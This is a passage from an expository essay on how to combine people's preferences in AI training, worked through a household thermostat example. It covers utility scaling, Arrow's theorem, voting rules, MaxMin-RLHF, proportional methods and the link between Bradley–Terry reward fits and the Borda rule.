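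Greaves argues instead that nobody had given "well-being" an exact scale before decision theory. Earlier utilitarians could say that one evening was better for someone than another, but their use of the word didn't determine how much better. On this view, Harsanyi proposed gambling-based utility as a way to make a vague term precise. He didn't confuse that utility with some other well-defined quantity, so the dispute is largely about words.

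That reply is persuasive about the history of the word, but it doesn't show that designers should adopt Harsanyi's scale. A household may reasonably decide that a cautious resident shouldn't get a different temperature just because they dislike gambles. The replies also concern the gaps within one person's scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they don't derive equal weights, and Greaves sets aside comparisons between people.

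### Ways of fixing a scale

Someone therefore has to choose the weights. If everyone gets an equal range, as in the second row of the table, each person can affect the total by at most 1. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. It suits the aim of giving everyone an equal say, but it exaggerates weak preferences. For example, a sixth resident who barely notices the temperature would get the same range as someone who can't sleep above 18 degrees.

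The result of giving everyone an equal range also depends on which options are listed. If the assistant adds a setting of 14 degrees, with a utility of 5 for each of the three residents and −2 for each of the two who prefer warmth, the range for those two grows from 2 to 6. Their normalised preference for 20 over 17 then shrinks to a third of its former size. The normalised totals become 4.3 for 17 degrees, 3.2 for 20 and 1.5 for 14, so the winner changes from 20 to 17 even though the added option finishes well behind.

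Equal variance uses all the options instead of just the best and worst. It subtracts each person's average score from each of their scores, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. With the original three settings, 20 degrees wins. But if the assistant lists 20 twice, as 20.0 and 20.1, and everyone likes both equally, the spreads change and 17 wins. Designers who use either method should choose the list of options before they see anyone's preferences.

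Equal budgets give each resident the same number of points to divide between the options. One version divides each resident's utilities by their sum, so that the resident's points add up to 1. Where zero is set on each resident's utility scale affects the result, even though the rule only adds points, because an option with a utility of 0 gets no points.

| Method | 17 °C | 20 °C | 23 °C | Winner |
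|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance | 1.44 | 1.96 | −3.41 | 20 |
| Equal budgets, with the original zeros | 2.59 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Equal budgets, with each person's worst setting at zero | 2.14 | 2.19 | 0.67 | 20 |

Point budgets make more sense when they cover many decisions. If each resident has 100 points for the whole winter, someone who hardly notices the temperature can save points for a choice that matters more to them, such as when to run the washing machine. The points then show how much one decision matters relative to that person's other concerns, although people may exaggerate to get their way. Equal budgets still treat everyone's concerns as equally important overall, which is doubtful if one resident is ill and the others are comfortable.

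All these methods set the unit by a formula. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng instead argues for using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea he takes from the economist Francis Edgeworth. If one resident could notice twelve such increases between 17 and 20 degrees and another only three, the temperature difference would count four times as much for the first. Because this unit is based on experience, it doesn't depend on which options are listed. But people would have to report tiny changes in happiness reliably, and someone who notices finer differences would gain influence even if their happiness didn't vary more widely. The unit also leaves out preferences about anything other than one's own happiness.

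The remaining option is to decide openly, on ethical grounds, how much each person's preferences should count. The household might agree that a resident whose circulation disorder makes cold rooms painful should count five times as much on this question. Such a judgement can draw on medical facts and ideas of fairness that no record of choices contains. It is also easier to challenge than a formula, because everyone can see the number and ask for reasons. Giving everyone's preferences the same range is an ethical judgement too, since it assumes that everyone deserves the same maximum influence.

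For a minor decision with no good evidence of how strongly each person feels, giving everyone's scores the same range over a fixed list of options is a reasonable default. When health or safety is at stake, explicit weights seem better. In either case, designers can calculate the result under several scales. In this household, 23 degrees never wins, so the assistant can safely rule it out, but it shouldn't present a choice of 17 or 20 as following from the data alone.

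### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

The household at least has a record for each person. Developers often pool comparisons from many people without recording who made them, which hides how strongly each person holds a preference, even if everyone uses the same scale.

Suppose people choose between replies A and B, and the Bradley–Terry model describes each person's choices. In the first population, 70% of people favour A by 1 unit and 30% favour B by 6. A's expected win rate is

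$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.002 \approx 0.512.$$

In the second population, everyone favours A by 0.05, which also gives A a win rate of 51.2%. No number of single, anonymous answers to this question can separate the two populations. Yet A's average advantage is 0.05 in the second and

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 6 = -1.1$$

in the first, so total utility favours A in one population and B in the other.

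Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option can win most comparisons even when its average utility is lower, because the curve relating strength of preference to choice flattens out. Increasing someone's preference from 1 unit to 2 raises the chance that they choose their favourite from 73% to 88%, but increasing it from 6 units to 7 raises the chance only from 99.8% to 99.9%. Suppose 70% of people favour A by 1 unit and 30% favour B by 6. A wins about 51% of comparisons, although its average utility is 1.1 units lower than B's. If the 30% favoured B by 60 units instead, A's win rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while its average disadvantage would grow to 17.3 units.

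Halpern and colleagues report that win rates can't reliably identify the option with the highest average utility unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with the utility gap. People who always choose their favourite don't meet this condition, since their answers show only the direction of the gap. A rule's distortion is the most utility it can lose because of this missing information, and it differs from rule to rule.

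### What a little more information recovers

Researchers have shown that slightly richer feedback can reveal much more about people's preferences, but each method assumes either that everyone's scales or behaviour share some feature, or that their utilities follow a particular pattern.

Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. In the first, about 72% of people give the same answer both times, because most of the 30% are nearly certain. In the second, 50% do. Saravanan and colleagues used the same idea to distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. Measuring average utility requires more repeats.

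*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many times each person must repeat a comparison for options to be ranked by average utility. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone answers with the same known amount of randomness. The obvious method estimates each person's utility gap between two options from how often they choose one over the other, caps the estimate at the largest possible gap, and averages the results across people. But if someone's true gap is already at the maximum, random errors can only lower the estimate, so averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias. With this method, detecting a difference in average utility a tenth of the size takes about 100 times as many repeats per person.

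One of their better methods scores a person who chooses A in W out of d repeats as

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad \text{where } H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k} \text{ and } H_0 = 0,$$

with utilities measured in Bradley–Terry units. Someone who chooses A ten times out of ten gets a score of 2.93, whereas the usual formula would give infinity. The number of repeats now grows only with the logarithm of one over the difference, so a difference ten times smaller adds a fixed number of repeats instead of multiplying them by 100. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. A randomised version needs only a constant number of repeats per person on average, although it sometimes needs more.

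That constant can still be large when some people feel strongly. In the first population, where the true average is −1.1, the method's expected estimate is +0.02 after one answer per person, −0.03 after five, −0.18 after ten and about −0.8 after a hundred. Few people would answer one question a hundred times, and those who remembered their earlier answers would break the assumption that repeated answers are independent. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

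Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, if different people are asked different questions. This is consistent with the result about win rates because the proof adds assumptions. It assumes that each person has their own weights on a shared list of features, as in the LoRe reward models, and that researchers can produce a pair of replies that differ in any desired direction.

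The method works because a person with fixed weights prefers every change that points within 90 degrees of their own taste, and the average of all those directions points along that taste. Researchers can therefore ask each person about one random direction, multiply each direction by that person's answer, and recover the population's average taste.

Two people with the same taste give exactly the same answers even if one cares ten times as much as the other. Ge and colleagues handle this by scaling every person's vector of weights to the same length. This assumes, before anyone answers a question, that everyone cares equally overall, which is similar to assuming equal variance.

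One comparison per person can't show how unequally an option affects people. If half the population has one taste and the other half has the opposite, every question splits 50–50, whatever the taste is. Asking each person two different questions shows which answers go together, and Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. A single graded question, such as whether someone strongly prefers A, is also enough for almost any definition of "strongly", provided that everyone applies the same definition, which may not hold if people use rating scales differently.

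**Best-of-three questions.** In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied cases where people who like one option are more likely to like another. Suppose residents of a large building compare 17, 17.5 and 23 degrees, and every pair splits 50–50. If their tastes for the three settings are unrelated, about a third of them should prefer each setting. But if everyone likes 17 and 17.5 almost equally, about half will pick 23 and about a quarter will pick each of the others. Pairwise comparisons give the same results in both cases, but asking people to pick the best of the three distinguishes the two.

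Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that both the average utilities and the correlations can be recovered from best-of-three answers if utilities across the population follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. They fix the overall scale by convention. Correlations help a system predict a newcomer's other preferences, but the answers still don't show directly how much any one person cares, because multiplying one resident's utilities by ten wouldn't change which of the three settings they pick.

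**Response times.** Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds up and the sooner the person decides. If v is the utility gap and b the threshold, the chance of choosing the better option is

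$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}.$$

Choices therefore reveal only the product of b and v. A hasty person with v = 1 and b = 1 and a cautious person with v = 0.5 and b = 2 both choose their favourite 88% of the time, but the cautious person takes four times as long on average. In the 70%/30% example, the people who strongly favour B would answer nearly three times as fast as those who mildly favour A if everyone had the same threshold.

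Echenique and colleagues prove that, with enough data, choices and response times together reveal the population's average utility gap, even if each person answers anonymously and only once. They don't need to know the threshold beforehand, but they assume it is the same for everyone. If it isn't, a cautious person's slow answers can look like weak preferences.

The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward on the same day and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. Each method's estimate of how much people cared about money and delay was compared with a benchmark, the average of estimates fitted to each person separately. On a measure where 1 means that the estimate and the benchmark point in the same direction, the method with response times scored about 0.998 and the method with choices alone scored 0.993–0.994. The improvement is consistent, but both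 scores are close to 1. The benchmark also came from Bradley–Terry models, so the unit for each person's strength of preference depended on how consistently they chose.

Standard datasets of chatbot preferences don't record response times. If developers start collecting them, they will have to separate the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading, which depends heavily on the length of the replies.

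## Choosing a rule for combining preferences

Even if the assistant knows how all five residents rank the settings, and the household has agreed on a common scale for its utilities, the assistant still needs an aggregation rule. Rules that all sound fair would lead to different temperatures. Three residents want 17 degrees and two want 20, so the assistant could let the majority decide. Majority rule works in this house but fails in some others.

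### A majority that goes round in a circle

Imagine a smaller house with three residents. The first ranks the settings 17, 20, 23, and the second ranks them 20, 23, 17. The third ranks them 23, 17, 20, putting 20 last because the boiler rattles at that setting.

| Vote | Who votes for the winner | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 17 against 20 | First and third residents | 17 |
| 20 against 23 | First and second residents | 20 |
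| 23 against 17 | Second and third residents | 23 |

Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the group prefers 17 to 20, 20 to 23 and 23 to 17. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If the assistant held a vote between two settings and then put the winner against the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order of the votes would determine the temperature.

### Arrow's theorem

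The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his result for a finite number of people who rank a fixed list of options, with ties allowed. The theorem sets five conditions for a rule that combines their rankings into a single ranking.

| Condition | What it requires | How a rule could break it |
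|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | It gives no answer if someone likes both extremes better than the middle |
| Social ordering | The result ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties | It puts 17 above 20, 20 above 23 and 23 above 17 |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result | It puts 23 above 20, although all five residents prefer 20 |
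| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want | It copies Ann's ranking every time |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result's order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two | It reverses 17 and 20 because someone has changed their mind about 23 |

If there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

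Geanakoplos (2005) proves this in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* by assuming a rule that meets every condition except non-dictatorship, then finding the dictator. To do this, he looks for an "extremely pivotal" voter, who can move an option from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top by changing only their own vote. Below, A, B and C stand for three of the options.

1. Suppose everyone ranks B either first or last. Then the group must also rank B first or last. If it didn't, there would be options A and C such that the group ranked A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Everyone could now move C above A without changing how they compare either one with B. By independence, the group's comparisons with B would stay the same, so A would still rank at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so the Pareto condition requires the opposite.
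2. Start with everyone ranking B last, so the group does too. Let people move B to the top of their rankings one at a time. By the end, the group ranks B first. Step 1 rules out anything in between, so B jumps from last to first when one particular person moves it. Call her Ann.
3. Let Ann rank A above B and B above C. Everyone who moved B before her keeps it first, everyone after her keeps it last, and they can all order A and C as they like. Between A and B, each person's preference is now the same as just before Ann's move, when the group ranked B last, so the group prefers A to B. Between B and C, each preference is the same as just after her move, so the group prefers B to C. The group therefore prefers A to C, as Ann does, whatever the others think. By independence, this holds wherever people rank B.
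4. The same argument with C in place of B finds someone who dictates between A and B. But Ann's move in step 2 reversed the group's order of A and B while everyone else's ranking stayed the same, so that person must be Ann. Repeating this for the remaining pairs makes her a dictator over all of them.

Despite the theorem, a rule can still work for some households. Majority voting meets the last three conditions and gives a consistent ranking for many groups. But designers usually choose a rule before they know what people will prefer, and any rule that meets the other four conditions will fail for some combination of rankings.

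### Ways out

Arrow's theorem does not apply if designers can compare people's utilities on a common scale instead of using only rankings. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A household that has agreed on a common scale can add its members' utilities, which Harsanyi's argument also supports, or compare them to see who is worst off. However, the result depends on the scale the household chose.

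A second escape is to serve only groups whose preferences have a helpful structure. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed along one line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The five residents' preferences fit this pattern. Three have their peak at 17 and like each warmer setting less, while the other two have their peak at 20 and like the settings on either side less. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of people, majority voting on single-peaked preferences always gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the median peak, which is the middle one when everyone's peaks are listed in order. The residents' peaks are 17, 17, 17, 20 and 20, so the winner is 17.

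The rankings of the three residents with the rattling boiler aren't single-peaked. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes Condorcet's three rankings single-peaked.

An even number of voters can produce ties that don't fit into one ranking. Suppose a sixth resident moves into the original house and ranks the settings 20, 23, 17. The group is now tied between 17 and 20 and between 17 and 23, yet everyone prefers 20 to 23. Hervé Moulin suggested adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. This restores consistency, but it gives the deciding vote to whoever writes the phantom's ranking.

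Temperatures, prices and noise levels can each be naturally ordered along a line. Chatbot replies differ in accuracy, tone, length and politics at once, so people's preferences among them are much less likely to be single-peaked. Discussion may help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

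A third approach is to choose at random. The assistant could draw one resident's name each evening and use that person's ranking, a rule known as random dictatorship. It would choose 17 with 60% probability and 20 with 40%. No resident is a dictator before the draw, and the assistant never picks a setting if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. (Maximal lotteries, which randomise only when no option beats all the others, would choose 17 every time.) A draw gives everybody a fair chance, but that may not satisfy the losers if the household is choosing a boiler for the next fifteen years.

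The last option is to give up one of the conditions. Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking is of limited help. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties needn't be, the only rules left are oligarchies, in which each member of a privileged subgroup can veto any strict preference. Dropping the Pareto condition would let the assistant choose 23 although everyone prefers 20, which is hard to defend unless people's preferences are meddlesome, as in Sen's example of the book. Most practical proposals therefore give up independence, and the best known is the Borda rule.

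### Five rules for one thermostat

Under the Borda rule, each resident gives two points to their favourite setting, one to the next and none to the last. The table below compares the Borda rule with four others, using the household's original utilities where a rule needs them. Two of the rules appear twice because their results depend on a further choice.

| Rule | 17 °C | 20 °C | 23 °C | Choice |
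|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: number of other settings beaten | 2 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| Borda points without 23 | 3 | 2 | – | 17 |
| Sum of utilities | 34 | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| Maximin: lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Product of utilities, measured from zero | 4,000 | 1,024 | 0 | 17 |
| Product of utilities, measured from each person's worst setting | 0 | 256 | 0 | 20 |

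**Majority voting** treats people as equals by giving each person one vote on each question. The case for it is very strong when there are only two options, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. With more options, it can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It always ignores how much people care. It suits minor decisions when nobody knows how strong the preferences are, especially if the people who lose one vote will often win others.

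**The Borda rule** favours options that people tend to rank highly, even if few people rank them first, so it is a natural way to find a compromise. Dividing each setting's points by ten, the maximum possible, gives its Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The scores are 0.6 for 17, 0.7 for 20 and 0.2 for 23. However, the choice between 17 and 20 depends on whether 23 is included. Removing 23 would make 17 beat 20, even though 23 was nobody's first choice.

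Changing people's opinions of 23 has the same effect. Suppose the two residents who prefer 20 change their ranking to 20, 17, 23. Nobody has changed their mind about whether 17 is better than 20, but 17 now gets 8 points and 20 gets 7. This sensitivity also gives people a reason to misreport their rankings.

It isn't obviously wrong to let people's opinions of other options affect the choice between two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie argues that in the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were relevant to choosing between George W. Bush and Al Gore because Nader was also on the ballot. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, explains that the Borda rule meets a weaker form of independence, under which the result for two options may also depend on how many options people place between them.

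That makes sense if the number of options in between indicates strength of preference, but it is misleading in this house. Two residents rank 23 between 20 and 17, so the Borda rule gives their preference for 20 over 17 twice the weight of each opposing preference. In the original utilities, the gap between 20 and 17 is only 2 for these residents and 6 for the others. The rule suits choices where the designers fix a varied list of options in advance and have no better evidence of how strong each preference is.

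**Adding utilities** follows the utilitarian idea that a benefit counts equally whoever receives it. It suits cases where people's gaps in utility between options are comparable and no loss is severe, or where there are enough decisions for everyone to gain from some of them. It does not protect someone who loses every time.

**The maximin rule** gives priority to whoever is worst off, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The rule would still choose 20 if the three residents who prefer 17 lost 600 each instead of 6, as long as they still ended up at 4. This is hard to justify when a low number represents slight discomfort, but more reasonable when it represents pain, illness or the loss of something people need. The rule also requires agreement about where to set each person's zero.

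**Multiplying utilities** favours outcomes from which everyone gains a fair proportion, since doubling one person's utility counts as much as doubling another's. John Nash proposed the product as a solution to bargaining problems. If a sensor made two residents' utilities five times as large, every setting's product would grow 25-fold and 17 would still have the highest product, whereas the same change reverses the result when utilities are added. Multiplying therefore needs no common unit, but it needs a baseline for each person.

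In Nash's theory, the baseline is what people get if they fail to agree. For the thermostat, this might be a default setting chosen by the landlord. Using each person's worst setting as the baseline instead gives them a veto over that setting. Two of the five residents like 17 degrees least, so their gains there are zero, which makes the product of all five gains zero however much the other three like it. Multiplying gains therefore suits negotiations with a real fallback and is risky without one.

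### Combining value systems

The household might prefer to agree on how much comfort and thrift matter, and let the assistant work out the settings from that. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the compromise that is closest to everyone's value system. They minimise

$$U_p=\left[\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,\bigl|R_i[j]-R_S[j]\bigr|^p\right]^{1/p},$$

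where $R_i[j]$ is the position or importance that person i gives to value j, $R_S[j]$ is the compromise, and $w_i$ is the person's weight. A larger p makes big disagreements count for more than small ones.

Suppose three residents give thrift 80% of the importance and the other two give it 30%. With p at 1, the compromise is the median, 80%, so the majority gets what it wants. With p at 2, it is the mean, 60%. With p at 3, it is about 58%, and as p grows toward infinity, it approaches 55%, halfway between the two extremes. In that limit, neither the weights nor the number of people on each side affects the compromise.

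Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result at 1 utilitarian and the result at infinity egalitarian. Those names fit only if a person's distance from the compromise measures how badly off it leaves them. The worst-off person in the house may have an ordinary opinion, while someone with an extreme opinion may be comfortable.

People can also disagree about what a value means in practice. The method therefore runs twice, once to combine people's judgements of how far each action promotes each value, and once to combine the importance they give to the values.

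In the main example, 34 European countries stand in for people, and the values are religiosity and permissiveness. Each country's degree of preference for religiosity is the share of its citizens who said religion was important in their lives. The next table gives the compromise, where a score above 0.5 means religiosity ranks first.

| p | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
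|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, Europe's leading value changes between p = 2 and p = 3, even though the countries' answers stay the same. Few people could say in advance whether 2 or 3 better fits their idea of fairness.

Two of the other results are also less reliable than they look. The 0.580 is halfway between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22, so the other 32 countries have no effect on it. The 0.504 is one of many equally good answers, because when p is 1, any number between the two middle countries' figures fits the data equally well. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the method, lists every country's figure. Seventeen are above 0.5 and 17 below, and the middle two are Lithuania, at 0.48, and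 Russia, at 0.51. The computer could just as correctly have returned 0.49, which would have put permissiveness ahead of religiosity.

The researchers meant this example only as an illustration. Their second case used answers from 795 residents of a Dutch municipality, who divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained why. An earlier study had used these answers to estimate how each person ranked five values. When p was 1, cost-effectiveness and protecting nature tied for first. When p was between 2 and 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. When p was infinite, all five values tied. Raising p from 1 to infinity cut the largest disagreement with any individual from three places in the ranking to two, but raised the average disagreement by up to 8%.

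The extremes were even less informative about which values were relevant to which policies. With p at 1, the consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy, because no link had majority support. With p at infinity, every value was half relevant to every policy, because each link had at least one supporter and one opponent. Only the mean kept useful detail, such as the 45% who linked leadership to having the municipality take charge. Designers who use this method should therefore compare several settings of p and be suspicious of a result that appears only at one extreme.

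Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, raise a more basic objection. Two people may both rank security first, though one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. The combined value system would still rank security first, but its averaged meaning might match neither person's. They suggest combining only similar interpretations, splitting a disputed value into two, or producing several value systems. They also outline a method for choosing the value system whose recommended actions differ least from those recommended by people's own value systems. That seems a better target, because the actions are what affect people, but Abia and colleagues don't test the method.

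They also recommend a high p when a minority needs protection, for example when only a few residents would benefit from replacing stairs with ramps. They suggest an intermediate p when wealthier people are more likely to take part. This second suggestion is doubtful because a high p gives influence to people with unusual answers, who may not be the ones missing from the data. Raising the weights of underrepresented groups would correct the imbalance more directly.

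### Training for the worst-off group

Developers of language models can build an aggregation rule into training. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the maximin rule to groups of raters. An algorithm first sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\min_u\bigl(\text{average score for group } u\bigr)-\frac{1}{\beta}\times\text{distance from the base model}.$$

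At each stage, the group with the lowest score determines the direction of improvement. Once another group falls behind, attention shifts to that one.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 and a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on simulated groups with different tastes. Compared with ordinary RLHF, it improved win rates by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the results worse for majority groups. That is encouraging, but helping one group without hurting another is possible only where their tastes are compatible. A reply can be both friendly and expert, for example, so training can add whichever quality was neglected without losing the other. But a thermostat can't be set to both 17 and 20 degrees, and choosing 20 leaves three residents 6 units worse off each.

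The method also has to identify which group is worst off. Comparisons don't fix the zero of each group's scores, so the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Measuring each group's improvement over the base model would give the scores a common starting point, though not a common unit. And if the algorithm treats a few careless raters as a group, training will give their errors a lot of weight.

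### Giving each view its share

Another approach gives each opinion influence in proportion to its support. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to choose each option about as often as people rank it first. Random dictatorship does this exactly, but it requires data on people's favourites, and developers often have only anonymous pairwise comparisons.

Such comparisons still limit how many people can have a given favourite. Anyone whose favourite is 20 must prefer it to every other setting, so the number of these people can't exceed the support for 20 in its worst head-to-head vote. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_i$ and choose option i with probability

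$$\pi_i=\frac{u_i}{u_1+u_2+\dots+u_M},$$

where M is the number of options. In the thermostat example, 17 gets 60% support in its worst vote, 20 gets 40% and 23 gets none. The probabilities are therefore 60%, 40% and 0%, exactly matching the residents' first choices.

The match isn't always exact, because different groups can produce identical comparisons. Suppose half the people in a building rank the settings 17, 20, 23 and the other half 23, 20, 17. Every vote is a tie. If half instead rank them 20, 17, 23 and half 23, 17, 20, every vote is still a tie, but the favourites are now 20 and 23. The method gives each setting a third in both buildings, so each favourite gets two thirds of its proper share and the rest goes to a setting that nobody ranks first. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can guarantee every favourite more than 2/M of its proper share.

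Proportional choice also conflicts with majority rule. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, would choose 17 every evening, so the supporters of 20 would never get their choice. Kim and colleagues add a setting, β, that adjusts the balance between the two aims by multiplying each $u_i$ by $e^{\beta u_i}$ before calculating the probabilities. (This β is unrelated to the one in RLHF.) The assistant picks 17 on 60% of evenings when β is 0 and on about 92% when β is 10.

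The test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. One measure was the win rate, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the recommended film to a random one from the list. The other measure calculated the fraction of its proper share that each film received, and took the lowest.

| Method | Win rate | Smallest fraction of proper share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
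| Proportional method, highest β | 78% | 0 |

Every film's fans were therefore sure of at least about half their share, but the average recommendation was much less popular. This trade-off matters more for a cinema with one screen than for a streaming service, which has little reason to accept the loss because it can recommend a different film to each viewer.

The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to name a favourite colour on behalf of 1,000 simulated people. The proportional method guaranteed each colour only 9% of its proper share. Direct preference optimisation guaranteed none, but its win rate against the original model was 86%, compared with 62% for the proportional method. On more ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the guaranteed share rose from 38% to 50% for groups that differed in preferred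 style, but only from 13% to 14% for groups that differed in preferred expertise, and the win rates hardly changed. The method works as intended on a short list of options, but it is far from giving groups their full share of influence over a chatbot's behaviour.

A related method, proposed by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira in 2025, trains several reward models instead of randomising one model's output. The ensemble should be "pairwise calibrated", meaning that if 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, reward models with 60% of the ensemble's total weight should score A higher. Training doesn't require raters' names or group labels, because the target is the share of raters who prefer each reply. They proved that a small ensemble can represent a varied population accurately, and in their experiments the method improved calibration.

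An ensemble can preserve consistent points of view. One of five models might always favour thrift, whereas a system that drew each answer separately could recommend thrift in one sentence and luxury in the next. But calibration doesn't guarantee that the models match real people. In the two buildings with tied votes, an ensemble with the first building's rankings would be perfectly calibrated for the second, even though nobody there holds either of its views.

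An ensemble also doesn't determine which model to act on. A developer can let users pick a model, show them several answers, or draw one at random, but a shared thermostat still needs a rule for which model to follow at any given time.

### Taking turns

When a choice comes up repeatedly, the household can divide the evenings between the groups without relying on chance. Suppose each resident gets one credit per evening. The assistant picks the favourite setting of the group with more credits, then deducts five credits from that group.

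| Evening | Credits of the three who want 17 | Credits of the two who want 20 | Setting | Credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 17 | −2 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 1 and −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 17 | −1 and 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 2 and −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 17 | 0 and 0 |

Over five evenings, each group gets exactly its share, and then the cycle repeats. With a random draw each evening, the two residents who want 20 would have an 8% chance of losing all five draws.

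Small changes to such a scheme can alter who benefits. Suppose everyone starts with one vote, gains another after each evening they lose, and returns to one after a win. The two residents lose the first evening by three votes to two, win the second by four to three, and lose the third by six to two. The assistant would continue to alternate between the settings, so two fifths of the residents would get their preferred setting on half the evenings. Designers should therefore simulate a scheme before using it.

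Taking turns needs no common scale, but it treats every evening as equally important. On the household's original utilities, the three residents average 7.6 per evening, down from 10 if the assistant always chose 17, and the other two average 2.8, up from 2. If those numbers are reliable, equal treatment substantially lowers the household's total utility. Letting people save credits for evenings that matter to them could reduce this loss. For example, a resident could give up a turn in October to be sure of a warm room when their parents visit in December.

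Taking turns doesn't suit some disputes. If a resident's illness makes a cold room painful, two warm evenings in five don't help much. A chatbot that gave opposing advice on alternate days would be even less satisfactory, because someone who asks a question once sees only one answer.

### Matching the rule to the decision

If a choice will come up again, the losers may win later, and if it is easy to reverse, a bad rule does less damage. The possible rules also depend on the available evidence, since someone with only rankings can't add up or compare utilities.

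| Decision | With comparable utilities | With only rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One-off, easy to reverse | Add utilities | Pick the Condorcet winner if there is one; otherwise use Borda points on a list fixed in advance |
| One-off, hard to reverse | Rule out options that leave anyone below an agreed minimum, then add utilities | Delay if possible, ask about serious harm, and require more than a bare majority |
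| Repeated, easy to reverse | Add utilities over the whole period, with a minimum for each person | Take turns in proportion to support |
| Repeated, with lasting or cumulative harm | Apply maximin to the harm, then add utilities among the options that remain | Exclude options that seriously harm someone, then take turns among the rest |

The thermostat choice is repeated and easy to reverse, and the evidence that the residents' utilities are comparable is weak. Taking turns is therefore a reasonable default, with 17 degrees on three evenings in five and 20 on the other two. If one resident shows that cold rooms make them ill, the household should switch to the rule in the last row and exclude 17 while that resident is at home.

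## Finding out which rule the training procedure applies

A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons is already using an aggregation rule, and a short proof shows which one in an idealised case. Real training differs from that case in several ways, some of which change which option wins.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose the developer repeatedly draws two options at random from a pool and asks a random person which one they prefer. Let $w_y$ be option y's share of the pool and $P(y \succ z)$ the share of people who prefer y to z, with a comparison between an option and itself counting as a tie. The Borda score of y is then

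$$B(y)=\sum_z w_z\,P(y\succ z).$$

Suppose also that the data are unlimited and that the reward model can give each option any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. Halpern and colleagues prove in three steps that the fitted scores then rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores do.

1. At the best fit, no small change to a score makes the recorded answers more probable. Setting the derivative for option y to zero gives $\sum_z w_z\,\sigma(r_y-r_z)=B(y)$, where σ is the logistic function. The average win rate that the model predicts for y therefore equals its actual average win rate.
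2. The left-hand side depends on y only through its score. It equals $f(r_y)$, where $f(t)=\sum_z w_z\,\sigma(t-r_z)$ is the same function for every option.
3. This function always rises with t, so one option has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

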